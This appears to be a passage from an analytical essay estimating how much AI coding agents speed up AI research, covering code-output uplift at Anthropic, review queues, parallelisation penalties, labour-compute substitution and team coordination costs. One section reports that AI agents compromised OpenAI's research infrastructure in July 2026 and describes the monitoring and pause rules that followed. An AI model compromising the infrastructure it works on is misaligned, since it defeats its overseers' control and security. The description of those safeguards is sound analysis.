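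Kwa also uses the table to argue against very strong bottlenecks. If the elasticity were zero, code output could at most have doubled, because half of the work on each project would not have sped up. At 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending 3.5% of their time on code, which he finds implausibly low. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Jones's median field has the same value, but Kwa treats it as a minimum. He also measures how well coding replaces a researcher's other work, rather than how well one phase of a company's cycle replaces another. His argument assumes that researchers write only as much code as is worth writing. If they write more because it has become easy and fun, their output could have risen eightfold even with stronger bottlenecks.

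Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. An agent may write a plotting script in seconds but be much less help with the code that controls a large training run. He assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes code is now about 23 times faster to write, high-stakes code is 2.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.49. Other divisions he finds plausible give an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

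Kwa sees three plausible ways in which the true uplift could be below 2. The first is that AI may make code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains this much of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, though the newer models weren't much wordier. The second possibility is that researchers may write a lot of code that is barely useful. At METR, people have redone a project's entire statistical method just as a sanity check. The third is that researchers may spend too much time coding.

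Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, takes these problems more seriously. He agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa which people the code figures cover. But Kwa's estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. A speed-up of just 1.3 there would raise the uplift from 2.83 to 3.22.

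Anthropic could settle much of this by checking how many lines of code Claude writes for a given function and how its researchers now divide their time. Until then, a factor of 1.6 to 2.8 seems a fair estimate of how much coding agents alone had sped up its researchers' work by the spring of 2026. That range is well below the eightfold rise in code, and it leaves out time spent waiting for other people.

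### How a review queue lengthens

Merged code has passed whatever review Anthropic requires, so the company's reviewers must have kept up with eight times the volume. Anthropic still calls human code review a bottleneck. Both can be true, because code can wait a long time for review even if reviewers eventually get through everything that arrives.

Suppose a review team can handle an average of 10 changes a week. Changes arrive at random times, and the length of each review also varies at random. In the standard queueing model for this situation, the average stay, including both the wait and the review itself, is

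average stay in weeks = 1 / (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

A change takes half a week on average to get through review when 8 arrive each week, and two weeks when 9.5 arrive. A 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the time, even though the team still has enough capacity for all of them, because reviewers can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. At 8 arrivals they are idle a fifth of the time, so they soon catch up after a rush. At 9.5 they are idle only a twentieth of the time, and one bad week can delay everything for a month. If 12 changes arrive each week, the backlog grows by two a week.

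A slow queue can cancel much of the gain from faster work. If each of the example firm's projects goes through this review three times, the extra week and a half per review adds 22.5 working days. The cycle then takes 82 days instead of 59.5, and the speed-up falls from 1.68 times to 1.22 times.

Anthropic expects the pressure on reviewers to grow. It argues that once Claude's code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review as fast as Claude writes, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development as a whole.

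AI can also review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change and looks for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When reviewers are working near capacity, even a small increase in capacity can greatly reduce delays. If 9.5 changes arrive each week, raising capacity from 10 to 12 changes a week cuts the average time a change spends waiting and being reviewed from two weeks to two days.

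It is less certain how much human review this could replace. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that the automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Its engineers had missed these bugs, so Claude is a useful second reader, though the other two thirds would have got past both. The comparison also leaves out the bugs that people did catch, some of which Claude might have missed, so it is better evidence for adding Claude to human review than for removing the humans. Benjamin Jones expects checking to matter a great deal in fields where one mistake can ruin a project, and thinks that AI's ability to verify its own work may decide how many tasks it can take over.

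### Delays that an organisation chooses

Reviews, approvals and safeguards take as long as the organisation decides they should, unlike an experiment that needs three weeks of computing. A company could clear any review queue in an afternoon by merging every change unread. Shortening these steps leads to more mistakes and accidents, and the number a company is willing to accept can change overnight.

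OpenAI's view changed in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that let training runs execute code in a contained environment. It soon restored the service with heavy restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows around them. The computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) dropped sharply. The company paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of its reinforcement learning on Astra-class models before 7 August was meant to test the new safety and security measures.

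The further restrictions of 7 August mostly moved computing power from Astra-class models to others. In the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. Astra-class models must therefore have been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis before the restrictions, and the total fell by only about 2%.

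Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may redirect research instead of slowing it. This is reasonable as a description of how busy the computers were, but it goes too far as a claim about progress. Researchers had presumably put their computing power where they thought it would help most, so the work they turned to was at best their second choice. If lessons from smaller models carry over to Astra, OpenAI lost little. If they don't, its most important project stood still while the computers ran at nearly full capacity. The computing figures are consistent with both cases.

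OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure computers, with safety and alignment work due to move first.

Some of the new safeguards also remain in place after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. More agents doing more work will probably set off more alarms, so this rule could cause more stoppages as research speeds up, unless the alarms become more accurate.

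A delay of fixed length also lengthens a short cycle by a larger percentage than a long one. A two-week pause adds ten working days, which lengthens the example firm's original cycle by 10% and its faster 59.5-day cycle by 17%. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could shorten future delays. But stronger models need stricter safeguards, and the pause in July followed a discovery that nobody would have predicted from trends in the agents' success rates. A forecaster therefore has to estimate these delays from how a company responds to danger, and allow for the chance that it will wait less because a rival is making progress.

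## Converting extra research labour into faster progress

Even a laboratory with no queues or safety pauses would get less than ten times the progress from ten times the research labour. Part of the shortfall depends on whether the extra labour comes as more researchers or as faster ones. The rest arises because ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power however many researchers design them.

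### More researchers and faster researchers

A laboratory of 100 researchers could get ten times as much labour by hiring 900 more people, or by having the original 100 think, read and type ten times as fast, which Cotra likens to putting each of them in a "time warp bubble". If a project needs ten ideas, each of which takes a week at normal speed and makes sense only once the previous one has been tried, the faster researchers finish it in a week. The larger staff still needs ten weeks, because nobody can start on the second idea early, and the new hires have to work on other projects.

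Extra researchers may also repeat each other's work. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one would, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

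Economists use a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In slightly simplified form it is

growth rate of A = θ × effort^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Effort is the amount of research going on at one time, and θ (theta) is a constant.

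The exponent λ (lambda) sets the parallelisation penalty, the loss from adding researchers who work at the same time. At λ = 1 there is no penalty. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many researchers count as 10^0.5, or about 3.16, times as many, and a hundred times as many count as ten times as many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a milder penalty, with λ at 0.75, so ten times as many researchers count as about 5.6 times as many. Some of this loss may come from communication, so a forecaster who also makes a deduction for coordination could count that part twice.

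If everything in a laboratory ran ten times faster, including experiments, a year's progress would take a tenth of a year whatever the value of λ, because the penalty applies only to adding researchers. To match that at λ = 0.5, a laboratory running at normal speed would need 100 times as many researchers and 100 times as much of everything they use.

### Ideas get harder to find

The exponent β describes how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets it at 2.4 for the economy as a whole. Each time the level of technology doubles, further growth becomes 5.3 times harder (2^2.4), so sustaining the same growth rate requires a growing number of researchers. If that number grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25%, a year.

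AI software has improved far more easily. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and assume that research effort, counting both people and computing power, has too. Under steady growth, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so here it is about 1. This figure is uncertain because other efficiency estimates they list go as high as tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.

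A laboratory that suddenly multiplied its research effort by ten, then let it grow at the old rate, would speed up only temporarily. With λ and β both at 0.5, its software would at first improve 3.16 times as fast as before. The pace would fall to 1.65 times the old one after a year and 1.3 times after two, because the laboratory would have used up the easier ideas sooner. Eventually its algorithms would be ten times as efficient as they would have been otherwise, a lead of about two years at the old pace. To stay faster for longer, the laboratory would have to keep its research effort growing faster than the old rate.

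### Epoch AI's ceiling on parallel research

The standard equation oddly implies that a laboratory with enough researchers could progress at any speed, even with a heavy penalty. At λ = 0.5, multiplying research effort by 10,000 would compress a year of progress into less than four days.

Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics work, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, he argues, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A better tool might help, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. He calls such tools parallelisation technology and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents.

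He proposes that effective research effort equals the smaller of the effort available and the amount that parallelisation technology can absorb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its tools could make good use of 20,000. Automation then gives it a million researchers. At λ = 0.5, the standard equation predicts an immediate speed-up by a factor of 31.6. With effective effort capped at 20,000 researchers, the factor is 4.5. If better tools double the cap every year, the laboratory needs more than five and a half years before it can use the whole million.

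Two features of AI research could create such a ceiling. First, some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but can't make any experiment faster than its longest chain of dependent steps. Second, researchers have to divide up promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

The ceiling matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves the algorithms that make it better at improving algorithms. Trammell finds that the usual prediction holds if the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. If the ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later and is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress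 without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much more dramatic result. In their simulation, which is based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But according to Trammell's July 2026 report, no model that economists or AI forecasters had used until then included parallelisation technology.

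A penalty that grows with the number of researchers could have a similar effect, even without a strict ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses the possibility that AI researchers would divide up the easily shared tasks first and leave the rest. It also includes a calculation in which a ten-million-fold increase in research input raises the economy's annual productivity growth from the usual 1.5% to only 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. With λ fixed at 0.75, the same increase would at first make growth almost 180,000 times faster.

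Nobody knows the ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than this ceiling, which may therefore be far above the number laboratories use today. He suggests looking for it by giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Even at that ceiling, AI researchers could still speed up progress by becoming more intelligent or more varied in how they think.

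### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, takes a less mathematical approach. It compares three imaginary AI companies with equal total computing power but very different amounts of labour. The H100 in the table is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
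| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person.

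SlowCorp's staff have one week to use as many chip-years as NormalCorp uses in a year. Most people would expect them to achieve much less. The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. If cutting labour this much slows progress at least tenfold, then adding labour on a similar scale should speed it up at least tenfold. The author's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of about 20. Anyone who finds that too high has to explain why losing labour would hurt so much while gaining it would help so little. The estimate covers only algorithmic progress at a company that has fully automated its research, which no laboratory has done in 2026.

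NormalCorp has five times as many researchers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. The steps are deliberately uneven because the parallelisation penalty probably gets heavier as a company grows. With λ at 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, the extra researchers multiply effective labour by 3.1 and 3.2 respectively. Including the 50-fold difference in time, each step multiplies effective labour by about 160, ignoring differences in quality.

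The argument still depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two matter equally. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, having 160 times more labour speeds up progress by the square root of 160, about 13, and having 160 times less slows it by the same factor. This is close to the author's guess. If the elasticity is 0.5, SlowCorp is about 80 times slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast. One can therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. The author anticipates this objection with the example of a wheat farm, where losing nearly all the water ruins the harvest but a hundred times more water hardly improves it.

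The author replies that AI research has already worked with very different amounts of computing power, which grew more than ten-million-fold in roughly the twelve years before 2025. It would be a strange coincidence if adding labour stopped helping exactly at today's level. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could raise the same objection about their own laboratories, but they would be wrong to conclude that faster thinkers would gain little.

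A commenter objected that the scarce resource may be experiments near the size of the largest current models, rather than computing power. Laboratories have far more chips than they used to, but their biggest models have grown too, so the number of such experiments they can run may have hardly changed. The commenter doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because they were too weak to show whether the idea worked. The author answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. The author estimated that this would mean training the final model with perhaps a thousand times less compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this strategy was plausible.

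Another objection was that SlowCorp would flounder for the uninteresting reason that today's research methods developed in companies with far fewer chips per researcher than its 625,000. A fair comparison would be with an industry that had always had so few researchers per chip, but nobody can reliably intuit how it would perform.

The thought experiment also leaves out the time a single experiment takes. It excludes any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running a computation for many years, since a real company would have only one calendar year. But a real company would also have to wait for its experiments to finish. A three-week training run would feel like almost three years to researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. They could plan other experiments in the meantime, but they couldn't learn from that one.

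### Can labour replace computing power?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute by looking at how much AI companies increased their number of chips per researcher as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

They collected 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job sites, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They estimated two versions of the research equation. The compute version combines labour with raw computing power, while the frontier-experiments version combines it with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. They assume this number is proportional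 to research compute divided by training compute.

The compute version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace chips. The frontier-experiments version gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

A simplified example with invented prices shows how the same data can give opposite answers about whether computing can replace research labour. Suppose wages double, the price of a computation falls to a tenth, and the largest models need a hundred times more computation. Relative to a researcher's wage, computing power is now much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment is more expensive because it costs ten times as much as before. Over the same period, companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on computing.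 If the input is measured as computing power, companies are buying much more of something that has become cheap, which suggests that it replaces labour well. If it is measured as near-frontier experiments, they are spending more on something that has become expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

The choice between these elasticities makes a large difference. The table assumes that labour and computing power matter equally at first, and that labour then becomes ten times as productive while computing power stays the same.

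| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort from ten times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | none |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | about 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | none | none possible |

Whitfill and Wu also tried other samples and methods. The frontier-experiments version always gave an elasticity close to or below zero. The compute version gave between 1.49 and 2.77 in most cases, but 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. Economists call two inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1, and in theory the scarcer input limits output. At 0.89, though, the limit is so high that it would hardly affect a laboratory.

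The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The problem is worst for the frontier-experiments version, because the ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the estimate can't show whether companies ran more or fewer of them as prices changed. The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. They call the findings on substitution inconclusive, which seems right.

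The most direct test would be to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Since this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers, which AI companies could do in an afternoon. The survey would ask how much more the managers would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

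Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled and calculates in four steps how much faster its researchers must have become.

1. AI has roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve.
2. Better software is only one source of that improvement, and more training compute is the other. If training compute has not sped up, software has to make up the whole difference, which requires it to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and about AI's part in it.
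3. Better software comes from both labour and experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives about 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, it may have to be about 10.

The second step rests on how much of the old progress came from software. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives a model's effective compute, so their growth rates add up:

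speed-up in software = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's share of earlier progress

Doubling total progress requires software progress to be 3 times as fast if software supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra's figures therefore correspond to a software share between a half and two thirds.

The research equation gives the fourth step. Speeding up software progress by a factor of 2.5 requires a labour uplift of 6.25 at the start. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, after three months at the new pace it will be about 1.5 times higher than it would otherwise have been. With β at 0.5, further progress is then about 1.2 times harder, and the required uplift rises to 9.4. After six months it is 14. Cotra's 10 is therefore reasonable for an acceleration that began recently, but too low for one that has lasted much longer, unless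 ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

The required uplift also depends heavily on the other assumptions. This table's baseline is a doubled pace, assuming that software supplied half of earlier progress and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. It leaves out the fourth step.

| Assumption changed | Speed-up in software | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 |
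| AI has sped up overall progress by 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| AI has sped up overall progress by 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| AI has sped up overall progress by 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Software supplied two thirds of earlier progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research instead of 0.5 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of a third | 3 | 27 |
| The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 | 3 | impossible |

The speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 are the lowest and highest that would not surprise METR. The figure of 1.7 comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts for acceleration that AI did not cause. A weight of a third for labour matches an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. An input's share of spending shows how much it contributes if the company divides its budget well.

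The last row conflicts with what METR measured. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of software progress, which would make the overall pace 1.5 times as fast. If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic by adding labour alone, either labour substitutes for computing power more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or software accounted for more of the overall progress than the baseline assumes.

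Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic's researchers also got more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. He uses a model from Redwood Research in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If both grow by the same factor beyond their old trends, tripling the speed of software progress takes three times as much of each, rather than 7.4 times as much labour alone. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

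He has identified a real gap in Cotra's calculation, although an incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many Anthropic bought. Running agents also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. How much progress to attribute to AI also depends partly on definitions. If a company gives its researchers more chips only because AI has made them more productive, one could reasonably count the effect of those extra chips as part of AI's effect.

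The informal staff reports of a twelvefold uplift only weakly confirm Cotra's result, since plausible changes to the assumptions move that result from less than 3 to more than 25. The same formulas also give the pace of progress for a given labour uplift, which is more useful for a forecast. In the baseline case, a labour uplift of 12 would make software improve 3.5 times as fast and raise the overall pace of progress to 2.2 times the old one. The uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in March would raise the overall pace to 1.5 times the old one.

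Hiring more researchers could hardly have produced the same result. With λ at 0.5 and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, tripling the speed of software progress would take 81 times as many researchers, or the same researchers working nine times as fast. Cotra doubts that any number of new employees could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

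Because new ideas keep getting harder to find, progress stays fast only if each new model speeds up researchers enough to offset the added difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large this speedup must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same kind of scale that METR used. They estimate that a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one point to the index. Progress therefore keeps accelerating if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

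The evidence available by September 2026 suggested a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI hardly helped researchers at the start of that period and quadrupled their output by the end, each point raised output by about 9%. This estimate is generous, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and describes labour rather than total research effort. If labour has half the weight in total effort, that effort only doubled, and each point raised it by about 4%.

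An average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimate that the uplift per point must have been growing recently. For example, if labour uplift rose from 4 to 10 after the spring of 2026 and labour has half the weight, research effort increased by a factor of 1.6. If Anthropic's models gained five points over that time, each point raised research effort by about 10%, which is still below the threshold. If they gained only three, each point raised it by more than 16%, and the acceleration could already sustain itself.

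## Estimating the cost of coordinating a research team

The research equation treats a laboratory's labour as a single quantity, however many people supply it. In practice, people on the same project spend part of their time coordinating with each other. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) is the classic account of this, written by Fred Brooks, a software engineer who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if everyone's work depends on everyone else's, each pair has to communicate. Five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190, so doubling a team roughly quadruples the number of conversations it may need.

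Brooks also claimed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers can't do much until someone has explained the project to them, and the people who can explain it are the ones doing the work. Suppose ten people have ten days of work left, and their manager adds five more. If each newcomer takes up all of one colleague's time for the first five days, only the other five people work on the project, and they finish 25 of the remaining 100 person-days. All fifteen then need another five days for the other 75. The project still takes ten days, even if the 60 additional pairs of people spend no time coordinating.

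### Why people don't specialise further

Brooks was concerned with deadlines, but the economists Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked more generally how finely a group should divide its work. They think the cost of combining specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market does, which was Adam Smith's explanation. Market size is the limit in a village, which can't keep a liver specialist busy. A city may have enough sick children to support a separate paediatrician for each common disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several of them. Paediatricians do specialise in liver disease and cancer, where the additional knowledge is worth the trouble.

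Becker and Murphy write this trade-off as

net output per member = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is what each member produces in a team of n people with general knowledge H. It rises with n because people get better at a job when they focus on a smaller part of it. C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. A team is at its best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B. Lower coordination costs can make the best team larger. For example, suppose each member produces √n units and loses 0.1n units to coordination. The best team then has 25 people, who each produce 5 units and lose 2.5. If the loss halves to 0.05n, the best team grows to 100 people and each member's net output doubles to 5 units.

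Besides meetings, C includes the losses caused by colleagues who shirk because they get only a small share of the result, and by colleagues who hold up a project to extract better terms. An AI agent that writes perfect status reports would not reduce either loss.

Becker and Murphy also argue that growing knowledge makes teams larger, because each person can master only a smaller part of it. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time they wrote. If AI speeds up the growth of knowledge, it could enlarge teams too. But AI also lets a generalist do a specialist's work, and if one person with an agent can do what used to take three specialists, the work needs two fewer handovers. Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, and in the results, published in December 2025, back-end engineers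 said they now build user interfaces themselves. One engineer said that building, scheduling meetings and revising, which used to take a couple of weeks, could take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room.

### How team size affects cycle time

The best team in Becker and Murphy's model is the one that produces the most per person. Someone forecasting cycle time needs to know which team finishes first. A simple model is enough to show how AI could change this. A project needs W days of work, which n people divide equally. Over the whole project, each of them also spends k days per colleague on coordination. The project then takes

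T = W/n + k(n − 1)

With W = 400 and k = 1, one person working alone needs 400 days. Ten people need 49 days, of which 40 are work and 9 are coordination. Twenty people need 39 days. Forty people need 49 again, because each of them spends 39 days coordinating. Adding one person to a team of n saves each member about W/n² days of work and costs each of them k days. The team is at its fastest when the two are equal, which gives

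best team size = √(W/k)

shortest time = 2√(Wk) − k

AI could reduce the work, the coordination or both:

| Change | W | k | Team size | Time in days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 1 | 20 | 39 | – |
| Work falls tenfold, team stays the same | 40 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1.9 |
| Work falls tenfold, team shrinks to the best size | 40 | 1 | 6 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Coordination falls tenfold, team grows to the best size | 400 | 0.1 | 63 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
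| Both fall tenfold | 40 | 0.1 | 20 | 3.9 | 10 |

If the firm keeps all twenty people after the work has shrunk, they spend 19 of their 21 days coordinating. Even the fastest team size gives only a third of the tenfold gain unless coordination also takes less time. Reducing coordination alone speeds up the project nearly as much as reducing work alone. If the firm always picks the fastest team size, the speed-up is roughly the square root of the product of the reductions in work and coordination.

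Throughput improves much more than cycle time. The original team used 780 person-days to finish one project, and the team of six uses 70. The firm could divide its twenty people into three teams of six, with two people to spare, and finish about ten projects in the time one used to take. This works only if the projects are independent, so that the teams don't have to coordinate with each other. In that case, coordination within teams may hardly reduce the benefit of AI.

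A company can estimate W and k from how its staff spend their time. Suppose eight people take 60 days over a project and spend a fifth of that time coordinating. Each person then spends 12 days coordinating with seven colleagues, so k is about 1.7 days per colleague, and W is 8 × 48 = 384 person-days. The fastest team size would be 15, but few managers would nearly double the payroll to finish in 50 days instead of 60. Most firms probably keep their teams below the fastest size for this reason, and smaller teams lose less of the gain from AI. If AI cuts the work tenfold and coordination still takes 12 days, the same eight people finish in about 17 days, a speed-up of 3.6. The team of twenty had a speed-up of only 1.9 when its size stayed the same, because it already spent almost half its time on coordination.

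### What the model leaves out

In the model, every pair of people has to coordinate, which is often unnecessary in practice. If a project divides into well-separated parts and each person deals with only four colleagues, coordination takes 4k days however large the team is, and adding people always helps. Firms also use layers of management to reduce the number of pairs that have to coordinate.

It also leaves out experiments. If the project includes a training run of 15 working days that nobody can shorten, the original time is 54 days instead of 39. Cutting the work tenfold then gives a speed-up of 2.0 instead of 3.3, and cutting both work and coordination tenfold gives 2.9 instead of 10. Time in a review queue would have a similar effect. A firm whose projects mostly wait for computers or reviewers will gain little from better coordination within its teams.

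Everyone in the model is equally good at everything, so the model leaves out the benefits of specialisation that Becker and Murphy describe. It also leaves out the time needed to train newcomers, on which Brooks's law largely depends, and the coordination AI agents need among themselves. People in the model never duplicate each other's work, whereas the parallelisation penalty allows for duplicated effort.

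Measured progress already reflects the time staff lost to coordination, so it needs no further correction. This applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before. A forecast needs a deduction for coordination only if it starts from how much faster people do their own work.

### Predictions of smaller teams

A similar formula gives a more pessimistic result in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which assumes that AI makes coordination between people more expensive. The paper treats a task as a long series of decisions and makes five assumptions about them:

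1. Each decision is roughly independent of the others.
2. A fixed share of the decisions is novel, meaning that an agent can't guess what the person wants.
3. The effort of checking grows with the amount of output.
4. The person knows from the start what she wants.
5. The agent learns nothing lasting during the task.

A task twice as large therefore takes twice as much human effort. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. The paper identifies the fifth assumption as the most likely to fail, since an agent that learned from each answer would ask fewer questions as the work went on. The first assumption is also doubtful, because one good instruction at the start can settle hundreds of later decisions.

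For teams, the paper replaces k with β + γτ, where β is the time spent keeping colleagues' intentions consistent, τ is how many times faster a person produces output with agents, and γ is the time spent integrating that output. In its example, agents that make people ten times as productive cut the human work from 5,000 units to 500 but raise the coordination time per colleague from 0.5 to 1.5. The fastest team shrinks from 100 people to 18, and the project takes 54.8 units of time instead of 100, a speed-up of only 1.8. The square-root rule gives the same answer, since work falls by a factor of 10, coordination time per colleague triples, and √(10/3) is about 1.8.

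These figures depend on the author's choice of numbers. In the example without AI, γ is zero, which assumes that people can combine their own work without any effort. If a unit of human output took as much effort to integrate as a unit of AI output, the original project would have taken about 110 units of time and the speed-up would be 2.0. The more important assumption is that the effort of integration grows in proportion to output. This seems right for a reviewer who reads every line, but too pessimistic if agents also do much of the integration.

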